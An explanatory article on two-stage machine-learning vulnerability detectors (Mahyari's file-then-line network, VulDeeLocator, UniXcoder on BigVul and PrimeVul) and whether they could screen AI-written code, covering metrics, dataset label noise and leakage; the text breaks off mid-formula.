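# Two-stage detection of vulnerable code as a screen for AI-written software

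## Two-stage detection and the task of screening AI-written code

Two-stage vulnerability detection uses learned models to search source code for security flaws. The first stage classifies a whole unit of code, usually a function or a file, as vulnerable or clean. The second stage examines only the flagged units and identifies the lines responsible. Researchers built and tested these systems almost entirely on human-written code, with flaws that had already been found, fixed and catalogued. AI systems now write much new code, and organisations need a way to check it before deploying it. A two-stage detector is a candidate for this task if its performance on human-written code carries over to AI-written code.

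### Vulnerabilities and the lines that cause them

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The CVE Program's *Terminology* adds that the flaw results from an underlying weakness, and that exploiting it harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. The programme gives each vulnerability in its catalogue an identifier and a public record, and people usually call both "a CVE" (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Each CVE concerns one flaw in one product. A second catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists types of weakness. CWE-787, for instance, is the out-of-bounds write in any product. CWE's *News & Events* (2026) counts 956 weaknesses in the version of October 2026. The catalogue of individual flaws grows much faster. *AI-Based Software Vulnerability Detection* (Shimmi, Okhravi and Rahimi, 2025) gives 321 CVE records for 1999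 and about 29,000 for 2023. The security body FIRST expects about 66,000 for 2026, according to *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026).

Programmers keep source code in files. A file usually holds several functions (called methods in Java), each a named block of lines of code that does one job. The short C function below adapts an example from the entry for CWE-120, copying data without checking its size, which is a special case of CWE-787.

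```c
1  void greet(char *name) {
2      char buf[24];
3      strcpy(buf, name);
4      printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
5  }
```

Line 2 reserves 24 bytes of memory. Line 3 calls `strcpy`, a standard C function that copies text up to and including the zero byte that marks its end, without checking whether the destination has enough room. A 23-character name fits with its zero byte, but a longer one runs past the end of `buf` and overwrites adjacent memory. Often the program just crashes. But `buf` is on the stack, the area of memory that also holds the address where the program should continue after `greet` finishes. According to the CWE entry on stack-based overflows, an attacker who overwrites this address can make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

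A function-level detector reports that `greet` is vulnerable, but not which of its five lines is responsible. Localisation identifies the lines that cause a vulnerability, in this case line 3. The difference hardly matters in a function this short, but in a 200-line function with a dozen copy operations, a reviewer given only the verdict would still have to find the lines at fault.

Even this example leaves some room for argument. Line 2 sets the size that line 3 exceeds, so a programmer might reasonably fix the overflow by changing either line. The verdict on `greet` also depends on code outside it, because no attacker can trigger the overflow if every function that calls `greet` first trims the name to 20 characters.

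Programmers have long looked for such faults with static analysers, which apply rules to code without running it. Typically, an analyser models how data and control move through the program, then searches for paths from a "source", where outside input enters, to a "sink", where that input can do damage. Human experts write the rules. Li, Zou and colleagues (2018) objected in *VulDeePecker* that this work is tedious and subjective, and that the resulting tools miss many vulnerabilities. They instead used a neural network that learns patterns from labelled examples. Both approaches can only approximate, because no static procedure can decide for every possible program whether it is free of vulnerabilities, as Ristea, McFadden and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direction for Detection*.

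### From files to functions to lines

The early learned detectors worked on large units of code. Le and Babar (2022), in *On the Use of Fine-grained Vulnerable Code Statements*, name Neuhaus and colleagues among the first, with a system that judged whole components and files. A flagged file can leave a reviewer with a lot of code to read, and function-level detection became popular mainly because it reduces that reading. In Le and Babar's collection of Java code, files averaged 301 lines and methods 35, so flagging a method instead of a file cuts the reading to roughly a ninth.

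The same reasoning extends to lines. Only 14.7% of the lines in the vulnerable functions Le and Babar studied were at fault. *Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* (2020), which covers software bugs in general, gives the example of a 100-line file with five defective lines, all inside a 30-line method. A reviewer would have to read 100 lines if the file were flagged, 30 if the method were flagged, and five if the lines were flagged correctly. In that study's defective files, 97% to 99% of the lines were clean.

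In these figures, a line is "at fault" if a fix for a known vulnerability deleted it from a function. Le and Babar collected these fixes from commits (saved sets of changes to a program). Labeling lines this way is common practice because marking them by hand across thousands of functions takes a great deal of work. The method finds no vulnerable line when a fix only adds code, such as a forgotten length check, so Le and Babar left functions fixed that way out of their data.

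Li and colleagues' detector classifies slices instead of whole programs or functions, which they considered too coarse because finding the fault inside a long function is itself hard. A slice gathers, across functions, the lines that affect or are affected by a chosen operation. For the `strcpy` call in `greet`, it would contain lines 1 to 3 and the lines elsewhere that produce the name, but not the `printf`. So a slice can include the caller that trims the name, which a detector confined to `greet` never receives. A flagged slice is still several lines long, so somebody has to work out which lines to change.

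The function is still the usual unit. Ristea and colleagues surveyed 87 highly cited detectors and found that 63% took in a function and returned a verdict on it, while 86% answered "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" without naming the type. They recommend choosing the input and output sizes separately, because a model may need a lot of surrounding code to judge a fault, but the developer needs a narrow answer. Two-stage detectors partly do this by taking in a large unit and returning a few lines from it. Arash Mahyari's hierarchical neural network starts from a whole file, and other designs start from a function or a slice.

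### Counting hits and false alarms

A first stage normally scores each unit and flags every unit that scores above a threshold the user sets. Four counts describe how well it did, and the table gives them for an invented batch of 1,000 functions, of which 20 are vulnerable.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Clean | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

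Recall is the share of vulnerable units that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged units that are vulnerable, 16 of 65, or 25%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean units that the detector flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Prevalence is the share of all screened units that are vulnerable, 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

It is easy to confuse precision with the false-positive rate. This detector wrongly flags only one clean function in twenty, and yet three quarters of its flags are false alarms, simply because there are so many clean functions to be wrong about. The relation between the measures is

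precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)).

Precision therefore depends heavily on prevalence, and vulnerable code is often far more common in research datasets than it is likely to be in a working codebase. In the dataset that Li and colleagues assembled, 17,725 of 61,638 examples (29%) were vulnerable. On data with that mix, the invented detector's precision would rise from 25% to 87%, with the same recall and false-positive rate. A high precision figure from such a test is a poor guide to how many false alarms a developer would face.

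Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a stricter setting flags 12 of the vulnerable functions and 10 of the clean ones. Precision rises to 55% and the false-positive rate drops to 1%, but recall falls to 60%, so the detector misses eight vulnerable functions instead of four. Li and colleagues note that a detector may not be usable if it raises many false alarms, and may not be useful if it misses many vulnerabilities. When they could not avoid both problems, they preferred to miss fewer vulnerabilities, as long as the false alarms stayed tolerable.

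### What a screen for AI-written code has to do

*The End of Code Review* (2026) describes a coding agent as a large language model that runs in a loop, reading and writing files and running commands and tests until it reaches its goal or a stopping condition. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that older completion tools suggested a line or block of code to a programmer, whereas agents take on entire tasks such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. In shared projects, the result is often a pull request, a set of proposed changes that developers inspect before merging.

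AI already writes a large volume of code. Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) reports that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) surveyed over 15,000 professional developers, who said that agents had fully written an average of about 47% of their code in the previous month. The two figures measure different things, and the second relies on developers' memory.

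Existing detectors are also an awkward fit for AI-written code because detection research has focused on C and C++, whose programmers rely on agents least. Among the single-language papers in the survey by Ristea and colleagues, 87% dealt with C or C++. In the developer survey, C and C++ programmers still write 38% of their code by hand, while agents write the largest shares, 54% to 55%, for developers who work mainly in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript.

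A screen before deployment has to handle this volume, and it probably has to cover all code, because many agents leave few traces that would identify the AI-written part. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, combined several methods and found 850,157 commits by the agent Claude Code in public repositories. A search for the agent's own account, the signal that most adoption studies use, found 3.3% of them.

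The screen must also miss few vulnerabilities, since an unflagged function may get no further security check before it goes into use. But every false alarm takes up human attention, which is already short. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision, so code review became the bottleneck. If most of the functions a screen sent to reviewers were clean, it would make this bottleneck worse.

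Reviewers also need to know where in a flagged function to look. The average method in Le and Babar's data is 35 lines long, so a reviewer who receives the 65 flags in the table has about 2,300 lines to read. If the second stage correctly names five lines in each function, that falls to 325. A vague flag is less of a problem when a person wrote the code, because the reviewer can ask them what a passage was for. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that an agent's session ends and leaves no colleague to question. Ristea and colleagues describe detection as the first step in a process that continues with triage, repair and testing, and these later steps also work better with the location and type of weakness than with only a yes or no.

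A two-stage detector can screen AI-written code only if its flagging of vulnerable functions, its identification of vulnerable lines and its false-alarm rate all carry over from human-written code. The flagging carries over if the first stage's recall, the share of vulnerable functions it catches, stays about the same when an agent has written them. High recall on catalogued human mistakes does not establish this if agents make different mistakes.

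Line-level detection carries over to AI-written code if the second stage still ranks the vulnerable lines near the top. Researchers often measure this by top-k accuracy, the share of vulnerable functions with at least one vulnerable line among the k highest-ranked. A detector could flag the right functions and still fail here, for instance by recognising that a function resembles vulnerable code without good evidence about which part is wrong. Failures in the first stage are less visible, and even a second stage that ranks lines very well can't help with a vulnerable function that the first stage didn't flag.

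The false-positive rate applies to the clean code, which makes up most of any batch. If agents write clean functions in a style that the first stage associates with vulnerable ones, that rate might rise from 5% to 10%. The batch of 1,000 would then produce 98 false positives alongside the same 16 real finds, and precision would drop from 25% to 14% with no change in recall. The prevalence of vulnerabilities may also differ in AI-written code, which would shift precision even if the detector behaved as before.

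## A file-then-line network, step by step

Mahyari (2022), in *A Hierarchical Deep Neural Network for Detecting Lines of Codes with Vulnerabilities*, described a two-stage detector in nearly its simplest form. Both stages are neural networks that work on C code. The calculations fit into three short formulas, which makes it easier to see how such a detector works and what its published scores depend on. The design is four years old, however, and many newer detectors start from language models pretrained on large amounts of code.

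### From C code to slices

Mahyari took the data and most of its preparation from the group behind VulDeePecker. In *VulDeeLocator*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2020) compiled each program into LLVM intermediate code, a simple language that some compilers use between source code and machine code. Each line performs one small operation. The lines below simplify what a compiler produces for the first part of `greet`, the function from the previous section that copies a name into a 24-byte buffer.

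```
1  define void @greet(i8* %0)
2  %2 = alloca i8*
3  %3 = alloca [24 x i8]
4  store i8* %0, i8** %2
5  %4 = getelementptr [24 x i8], [24 x i8]* %3, i64 0, i64 0
6  %5 = load i8*, i8** %2
7  %6 = call i8* @strcpy(i8* %4, i8* %5)
```

Line 3 reserves the 24 bytes. Line 5 finds the address of the first byte, line 6 fetches the address of the name, and line 7 makes the copy. The single C statement `strcpy(buf, name)` has become lines 5 to 7, and names such as `buf` have disappeared.

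Compiling also makes explicit some information that is implicit in the C text. One example program in *VulDeeLocator* fills a buffer up to a length written as `N<m?N:99`, where `N` is a macro, a name the programmer has defined as 100. In the intermediate code, 100 replaces `N`, and the choice between the two lengths becomes an explicit comparison with two branches. When Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of input on synthetic and academic programs, using intermediate code cut their detector's false-positive rate from 5.1% to 0.5% and the share of vulnerable slices it missed from 11.7% to 4.3%. However, the method cannot handle code that does not compile.

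The next step is slicing, which starts from four kinds of program element: calls to library functions, array definitions, pointer definitions and arithmetic expressions. `greet` contains at least three starting points, the array `buf` and the calls to `strcpy` and `printf`. A slicing tool then cuts a slice of the intermediate code around each one. A slice can extend into other functions and files. If one function calls another, the second function's lines go directly after the call. A slice for the `strcpy` call might begin in the program's main function, where the name comes in, and continue inside `greet`.

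The 14,511 programs in the collection produced 157,692 slices, about eleven per program, and 40,450 of the slices (26%) were vulnerable. A slice is labelled vulnerable if it contains a line known to be faulty, and clean otherwise, even if it comes from a vulnerable program. In the real programs, the faulty lines are those that the fix deleted or moved, so the collection leaves out faults that a programmer fixed only by adding code, as Le and Babar's data did.

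The first stage classifies one of these slices at a time, not a whole file, although Mahyari writes of first detecting vulnerable "source codes". The slicing tool has already removed much of the irrelevant code before the network receives a slice. Classifying a whole file would require combining the results for its slices, and a file with eleven slices gives the first stage eleven chances to raise a false alarm.

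Mahyari also removed the lines that call or begin the programmer's own functions, but kept the lines inside them, so that the functions' names could not influence the result. To save computing time, Mahyari then excluded every program with 265 or more lines of intermediate code. The five lines of `greet` compile to about eleven, and at that ratio the limit is roughly 120 lines of C. Mahyari maintains that the limit does not reduce the method's scalability, but reports no test on longer programs.

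### From lines to verdicts

The network takes numbers as input, so Mahyari turned each line into a vector (a list of numbers) using a fixed vocabulary. The intermediate code contained 20,086 different words, where a word is anything between two spaces. Each line's vector has 20,086 positions, with a 1 for every word that occurs in the line and a 0 everywhere else. The vector for the `strcpy` line has a 1 for `call`, the function's name, each of the variables `%4`, `%5` and `%6`, and a few other symbols.

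This encoding, called a bag of words, lets the network connect lines that use the same variable, since the line that defines `%4` also has a 1 in that position. But it does not record the order of the words within a line. Copying `%5` into `%4` and copying `%4` into `%5` produce the same vector, although only one writes the name into the buffer. It also treats numbers as words, so the vectors don't show that 25 is larger than 24. A word outside the vocabulary, such as a library function that no program in the collection called, has no position.

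A two-layer encoder then compresses each vector:

H(t) = ReLU(W₁ × ReLU(W₀ × x(t)))

Here x(t) is the vector for line t, and W₀ and W₁ are tables of weights that the network learns during training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, H(t), is a much shorter vector. VulDeeLocator used word vectors from a separate training step, whereas Mahyari trains the encoder together with its classifier and credits much of the higher accuracy to this difference.

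The encoded lines go in order into a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM processes a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier items, using learned "gates" that control how much of the old summary to keep. Mahyari chose it because a line of code can depend on a distant one, as when a program defines a variable in line 1 and changes it in line 25. A bidirectional LSTM consists of two LSTMs, one running from the first line to the last and the other in reverse. At line t, the forward summary h_F(t) covers the lines from the first through t, and the backward summary h_B(t) covers those from t through the last.

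For the first stage, the network joins the final summaries from both directions into a single vector h, which represents the whole slice, and computes a verdict:

Ŷ = ReLU(W₃ × ReLU(W₂ × h))

Mahyari treats Ŷ as the estimated probability that the slice is vulnerable. ReLU can return numbers above 1, so the program presumably includes a step that the formula omits.

If the verdict is "vulnerable", the second stage computes a similar verdict for each line:

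ŷ(t) = ReLU(W₅ × ReLU(W₄ × [h_F(t), h_B(t), x(t)]))

The square brackets join three vectors end to end: the two summaries at line t, which provide the context, and the line's own bag of words. The context matters because a `strcpy` into a large enough buffer would have almost the same bag of words as the one in `greet`. The two calls differ in how many bytes an earlier line reserved, and that information can reach the classifier only through h_F(t).

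The encoder, the LSTM and the first classifier learn together from equal numbers of vulnerable and clean slices. The line classifier learns separately, from vulnerable slices only. Each of its training rounds uses all the vulnerable lines and an equally large random sample of the clean ones.

VulDeeLocator works in the opposite direction. It has no gate, because it classifies the slice from the results for its lines. Its network scores every token (a word or symbol) in the slice, and each line takes the score of its highest-scoring token. VulDeeLocator flags lines that score above a threshold, for example 0.5, and classifies a slice as vulnerable if at least one line is flagged. During training, a mask zeroes the scores of all tokens outside the vulnerable lines of a vulnerable slice, so that only the vulnerable lines affect what the network learns. The output averages about three lines,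 against an input of, for example, 32. Mahyari objected that this identifies an area of several lines instead of the exact line.

### The whole-code results and the data behind them

Mahyari repeated the whole-code experiment with five random training samples. Accuracy, the share of all items that the network judged correctly, ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. F1 ranged from 96.3% to 98.3%. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only if both precision and recall are high. In the same comparison, VulDeeLocator's accuracy was about 82% and its F1 about 73%. One can estimate from accuracy and F1 that about 24% of the test items were vulnerable. That is close to the 26% of slices that were vulnerable in the full collection, which supports the reading that the test items were slices.

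The comparison with VulDeeLocator probably overstates the improvement. Li and colleagues measured VulDeeLocator's accuracy at 98.8% on synthetic and academic programs, about the same as Mahyari's result, and 82.8% on real programs. Mahyari does not report the two groups separately. The balanced training samples may also have put VulDeeLocator at a disadvantage. The collection has about three clean slices for every vulnerable one, so balancing it means discarding about two thirds of the clean slices. When Li and colleagues tried discarding clean slices, their detector's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 72.9% and its false-positive rate rose from 0.5% to 30.3%. Mahyari discarded slices at random, which may do less damage than their method.

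The origin of the programs is a larger concern. Only 2,182 of the 14,511 came from real software such as the Linux kernel and FFmpeg. The other 12,329 (85%) were synthetic or academic programs from the Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD), which the US standards institute NIST maintains for testing analysis tools. Black (2025), in *The Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD)*, describes most of its contents as synthetic programs of a page or two. For the Juliet test suite, a large part of SARD, a generator expanded each base program into up to 30 variants.

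Black advises the greatest care in training machine learning systems on Juliet, because many of its variants are effectively duplicates and function names can reveal whether the code is vulnerable. Mahyari removed function names, which should help with the second problem but may not solve it completely. Global variables keep their names in LLVM code, and one of the test programs that Li and colleagues reproduce has a global variable whose name ends in "badData". If such names stayed in the vocabulary, the network could have learned to rely on them.

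Slicing can make the duplication worse, because different starting points in a short program may lead to the same slice. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) found that between 62% and 67% of the samples two earlier slice-based detectors produced from SARD and from real programs in the US National Vulnerability Database were duplicates. No comparable count exists for Mahyari's slices, but a network scores well on a test sample if it was trained on an identical one.

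A split by date would reduce this risk for the real programs. Mahyari describes the training data as vulnerabilities reported before 2017 and the test data as vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2019. But Li and colleagues, who created the dataset, say that its real vulnerabilities all date from before 2017 and that they split the programs at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. The later vulnerabilities appear only in a separate trial on 200 files from three products, in which VulDeeLocator found 18 vulnerabilities and raised four false alarms. If Mahyari used the random split, variants of the same synthetic program probably ended up in both the training and test sets.

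VulDeeLocator's results are the most direct evidence of how this affects the scores. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.5% on synthetic test programs to 12% on real ones, and the share of vulnerable slices it missed rose from 3.8% to 24%. Mahyari's network was trained on the same collection, so its scores would probably drop similarly on real programs.

Detectors trained only on synthetic code can do much worse on real code. Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, trained LineVul, a widely studied function-level detector, on Juliet. Its F1 was 94.5% on Juliet, but 54.0%, 10.7% and 51.2% on three collections of real code, and 4.4% on recent vulnerabilities in Linux and Chromium. About 2% of the functions in that last test were vulnerable and the detector's precision was 2.3%, so the functions it flagged were hardly more likely to be vulnerable than functions picked at random.

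Slices may carry over to real code better than whole functions do. Arasteh and Hauser (2025), in *When Machine Learning Meets Vulnerability Discovery*, compared two of their own detectors for compiled programs, both trained on Juliet. Of 24 vulnerable functions from Debian packages, the function-level detector found two and the slice-based one found 17. They attribute the difference to slices leaving out most of a large function's unrelated code. However, the sample is small, and at least some of their testing started from the known location of the fault, which a screen would not have.

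### Checking the line-level error rates

For the second stage, Mahyari reports an average accuracy of 97.6%. The false-positive rate across the five runs is 14.9% to 22.5%, and the false-negative rate, the share of vulnerable lines that the classifier misses, is 0.7% to 0.8%. Mahyari interprets the high false-positive rate as a sign that the classifier "stays on the safe side" and marks every line that might be vulnerable. This would suit a screen, since a reviewer would read some extra lines but miss almost nothing.

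The figures do not fit together, though, under the usual definitions. If v is the share of lines that are vulnerable, then

1 − accuracy = false-positive rate × (1 − v) + false-negative rate × v.

In the first run, the accuracy is 97.47%, the false-positive rate 22.46% and the false-negative rate 0.73%. Solving for v, the share of lines that are vulnerable, gives 91.7%, and the other four runs give almost the same value. But Mahyari states that vulnerable code has only a few vulnerable lines. If that were true of these lines, a false-positive rate of 22% would by itself push the accuracy far below 97%.

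The most likely explanation is that the paper swapped the two rates. This is an inference from the published numbers, and Mahyari has not made this correction. The table compares the two readings.

| | Rates as printed | Rates swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lines that are vulnerable | about 92% | about 8% |
| Vulnerable lines missed | 0.7% to 0.8% | 14.9% to 22.5% |
| Good lines wrongly flagged | 14.9% to 22.5% | 0.7% to 0.8% |
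| F1 that follows from these rates | 98.6% to 98.9% | 83.5% to 87.6% |
| F1 that Mahyari reports | 85.8% to 88.4% | 85.8% to 88.4% |

The swapped reading is consistent with the statement that most lines are good, and it gives an F1 within about two points of the reported value, while the printed rates give one that is off by more than ten points. The remaining gap might come from how Mahyari averaged F1, which the paper does not explain.

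With the rates swapped, the share of vulnerable lines is 8.3% in all five runs, as it should be if they used the same test data. "False-positive rate" could instead mean the share of flagged lines that are good, which would also produce an F1 near the reported one. But the share of vulnerable lines would then have to vary between about 9% and 11% from run to run.

A classifier trained on equal numbers of good and vulnerable lines would normally flag too many lines rather than too few when most of them are good, which counts against the swap. This tendency seems unlikely to outweigh the arithmetic, but only the original predictions could settle the matter.

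If the rates are swapped, the second stage behaves differently from Mahyari's description. In 1,000 lines of vulnerable code, about 83 would be at fault. At the first run's rates, the classifier would miss about 19 of these and wrongly flag about seven good lines. A reviewer could mostly trust the lines it flags but could not safely ignore the rest. The reported accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that called every line good would be right about 92% of the time.

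Accuracy is a poor basis for comparison with VulDeeLocator for the same reason. Li and colleagues used intersection over union, which is the number of lines that are both vulnerable and flagged, divided by the number that are either. If lines 2 and 3 are vulnerable and a detector flags lines 3 and 4, the score is one in three. VulDeeLocator's better version averaged 36% on synthetic programs and 33% on real ones. Mahyari considers the measure meaningless for a system that identifies exact lines, but it can be calculated from F1 as F1 ÷ (2 − F1). Mahyari's reported F1 corresponds to 75% to 79%. That suggests a real improvement in localisation, even though the tests differ. VulDeeLocator's score is an average over slices and counts lines of C, while Mahyari's F1 counts lines of intermediate code and covers only code already known to be vulnerable.

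### What the gate does to false alarms

Mahyari claims that the two-step design reduces false alarms about lines, because the system looks for vulnerable lines only in code it has already judged vulnerable. This reasoning is sound for clean slices. A line classifier working alone would have to judge every line of every clean slice, so even a small error rate would produce many false alarms. In the two-step design, a line in a clean slice can be flagged only if both classifiers make a mistake. (A later section works out how the two error rates combine.) The accuracy and F1 figures from Mahyari's whole-code test imply that the first stage let through at most about 2.4% of the clean slices.

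However, Mahyari did not run the line classifier with and without the gate, so the size of the reduction is unknown. Mahyari also trained and tested the classifier only on vulnerable code, where every slice contained at least one vulnerable line. When the first stage wrongly flags a clean slice, the classifier should flag no lines, but nobody has measured how often it does this. It might correct the first stage's mistake by rejecting every line, or it might flag whichever line most resembles a fault, such as a `strcpy` into a buffer that is large enough.

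There is some reason to expect the worse outcome, because something in the wrongly flagged slices resembled vulnerable code closely enough to trigger the first stage. The line classifier also takes its context from the same LSTM that produced the mistaken classification, so the two classifiers' errors are unlikely to be independent. The line classifier's error rate may therefore be much higher on wrongly flagged slices than on the good lines of vulnerable slices, whichever of the two printed figures applies there.

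## How the first stage flags functions

Mahyari's network was trained from scratch on one collection of C slices. Most newer first stages start with a language model already trained on millions of functions, which researchers then train further to classify one function at a time. CodeBERT and UniXcoder, with about 125 million adjustable weights each, are common choices. Published F1 scores for UniXcoder range from 2% to 94%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the data.

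### From a pre-trained model to a classifier

Pre-training needs no vulnerability labels. The training program hides some of the tokens in a piece of code, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. A token is a word, a symbol or a fragment of a word. `strcpy` might be split into `str` and `cpy`, so the model can represent names that were not in its training data, which Mahyari's fixed vocabulary could not do. *Outside the Comfort Zone* (Guo, Patsakis and colleagues, 2024) puts CodeBERT's training collection at 2.4 million functions. It covers six languages, including Java and Python but not C or C++. CodeBERT and the basic UniXcoder therefore first learn C when researchers train them to find vulnerabilities in it.

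To classify a function, the model turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers and revises these vectors in 12 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from the other tokens to each token's vector. The vector for `buf` in the `strcpy` call can thus pick up information from the line that reserved 24 bytes. After the last layer, a single vector h represents the whole function. It is usually either the vector of a special token at the start or an average over all tokens. A small added layer, the classification head, converts h into a probability that the function is vulnerable:

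p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h multiplies each number in h by a learned weight and adds up the results, and b is one more learned number. The head's weights start out random. Further training, called fine-tuning, adjusts them together with the weights of the whole model to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

L = −[y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 for a vulnerable function and 0 for a clean one. For a vulnerable function, the loss is 0.11 if p = 0.9 and 2.30 if p = 0.1.

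A model can get a low value of this loss while flagging almost nothing. Suppose one function in 33 is vulnerable. A model that gave every function a probability of 0.03 would have an average loss of 0.14, compared with 0.69 for a model that gave every function 0.5. The first model would have learned only how rare vulnerabilities are, and at a threshold of 0.5 it would never flag anything. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, tried to counter this by multiplying the loss on vulnerable functions by 5 to 40. UniXcoder's F1 rose slightly, but it still missed about 90% of vulnerable functions when they held its false-positive rate to 0.5%.

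Another limit is that CodeBERT accepts only 512 tokens, and the usual practice is to cut off the rest of the function. At ten tokens a line, that is about 50 lines. The C and C++ functions used in *To Err Is Machine* (Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) averaged 168 lines. If the fault is in line 120, the classifier is trained on a function labelled vulnerable with the fault missing, and it can reduce its loss only by using something else in the opening lines. In *Data and Context Matter*, Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2025) doubled UniXcoder's limit to 1,024 tokens, and its F1 on one widely used dataset rose from 84.7% to 94.2%.

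### Labels from fixing commits

Fine-tuning requires thousands of labeled functions, and researchers get most of these from commits that fix a known vulnerability. They look up a CVE, find the commit that fixed it, and label the old version of every function the commit changed as vulnerable. They label the new versions as clean, along with the functions the commit didn't change.

The weak point of this labeling is the assumption that a fix changes only vulnerable functions. If a programmer repairs `greet` by adding a length argument and a bounded copy, the same commit has to update the two functions that call it. The programmer may also tidy the spacing in a third function. All four functions then get the label "vulnerable", although only `greet` was. Some faults also depend on several functions together, so no single one is clearly vulnerable. The clean labels can be wrong too, because some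 patches do not fully remove the fault.

Research in this area often uses three datasets built from commits. BigVul gathered fixes for CVEs from 2002 to 2019. Devign covers two projects, FFmpeg and QEMU. Its creators had people judge whether each commit was about security, but then labelled every changed function as vulnerable. Ding and colleagues found that many of the commits did not fix a vulnerability. They tried to improve on this with PrimeVul, which merges BigVul with three other collections but applies stricter rules. It labels a function as vulnerable only if it is the only function the commit changed, if the CVE's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database names it, or if the entry names its file and the commit changed nothing else in that file.

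| | BigVul | Devign | PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 188,636 | 25,872 | 235,768 |
| Share labelled vulnerable | 5.8% | 42% | 3.0% |
| "Vulnerable" labels that were correct | 25% | 24% | 86% to 92% |
| Vulnerable test functions with an exact copy in the training data | 12.7% | 0.6% | 0% |

The Devign and PrimeVul label figures come from three people checking samples of 50 functions, so the percentages could be off by about ten points. The BigVul figure comes from an earlier study. Even so, the difference is very large. A classifier trained on BigVul mostly learns to recognise functions that programmers change during security fixes, which is a different task from recognising vulnerable ones. But PrimeVul's rules leave out many vulnerabilities that involve several functions.

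### What cleaner data did to the scores

Ding and colleagues also changed how they separated training from test data. They removed duplicate functions, ignoring differences in spacing. They then sorted the commits by date, trained on the oldest 80% and tested on the newest 10%, and kept functions from the same commit in the same set. A random split can put a later fix in the training data and the older vulnerable version in the test data, but a detector in real use could not have trained on a fix that didn't exist yet. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) examined 90 datasets where overlap between training and test data could matter, and found that 49 did not address it.

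When Ding and colleagues trained and tested UniXcoder on BigVul, its F1 was 65.5%. The BigVul-trained model scored only 1.9% on PrimeVul, and training on PrimeVul raised this only to 21.4%. StarCoder2, which has more than 50 times as many weights, scored 68.3%, 3.1% and 18.1% in the same three tests. Despite its F1 of 1.9%, the BigVul-trained UniXcoder had 97.3% accuracy on PrimeVul, the same as a program that labels every function clean.

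Some of the fall in F1 occurs because vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul, which lowers precision. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate does not depend on how rare they are. With at most 0.5% of clean functions flagged, UniXcoder's recall was 38% on BigVul and 11% on PrimeVul, so most of the decline came from worse detection. Among 1,000 functions, 20 of them vulnerable, the PrimeVul-trained model would find about two and raise up to five false alarms. Ding and colleagues changed the labels, the handling of duplicates and the split together, so their results do not show how much each change contributed to the decline.

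The last test paired each vulnerable function with its patched version, using only pairs that shared at least 80% of their text. The two versions have nearly the same length, names and style, so a classifier has to respond to the fault itself to tell them apart. The PrimeVul-trained UniXcoder gave both functions the same label, usually "clean", in 97% of the 564 test pairs. It labelled both correctly in 1.6% of pairs (about nine) and both incorrectly in 1.2% (about seven), so when it gave the two versions different labels, the labels were about as likely to be reversed as correct.

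Large language models of the time did little better when researchers simply asked them whether a function was vulnerable. On average, the 14 models that Steenhoek and colleagues tested in early 2024 judged both functions correctly in 16% of pairs and both incorrectly in 14%. Newer models are much stronger, but researchers still use the test. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), for example, uses PrimeVul's pairs to study how language models respond to warnings from static analysers.

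The paired test measures whether a screen can tell copies with a proper length check from copies without one. A screen constantly receives both kinds, which answers the objection that it rarely receives a function and its patched twin in the same batch. A stronger objection, which Ding and colleagues acknowledge, is that whether a function is vulnerable may depend on its callers, as it can with `greet`. In that case, even an expert could not decide from the function alone.

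### The X-LocVul audit

*X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of a pre-trained first stage. Le and Huynh built a pipeline in which UniXcoder flags functions, a second model marks a suspect line in each flagged function, and a third explains the problem. They wanted to find out whether each stage passes useful information to the next. They used data from BigVul and PrimeVul, which they say they split by project, commit and date, and they trained most of their detectors five times with different random starting points.

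The baseline for the detectors is a much simpler one, a logistic regression that uses only the words in a function. It applies the same kind of formula as UniXcoder's classification head, but directly to the words, with no pre-trained model. The table also shows two versions of UniXcoder trained to predict the CWE type as a second task.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | MCC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
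| Word-based classifier | 53.3% | 16.96% | 10.2% | 0.129 | 0.089 |
| CodeBERT | 2.3% | 0.06% | 4.1% | 0.071 | 0.085 |
| UniXcoder | 4.2% | 0.11% | 7.3% | 0.115 | 0.134 |
| UniXcoder with true CWE labels | 4.7% | 0.11% | 7.7% | 0.145 | 0.146 |
| UniXcoder with shuffled CWE labels | 4.7% | 0.09% | 8.2% | 0.154 | 0.147 |

MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how closely the verdicts match the labels. Writing TP and FP for correct and false flags, and TN and FN for clean and vulnerable functions left unflagged, it is

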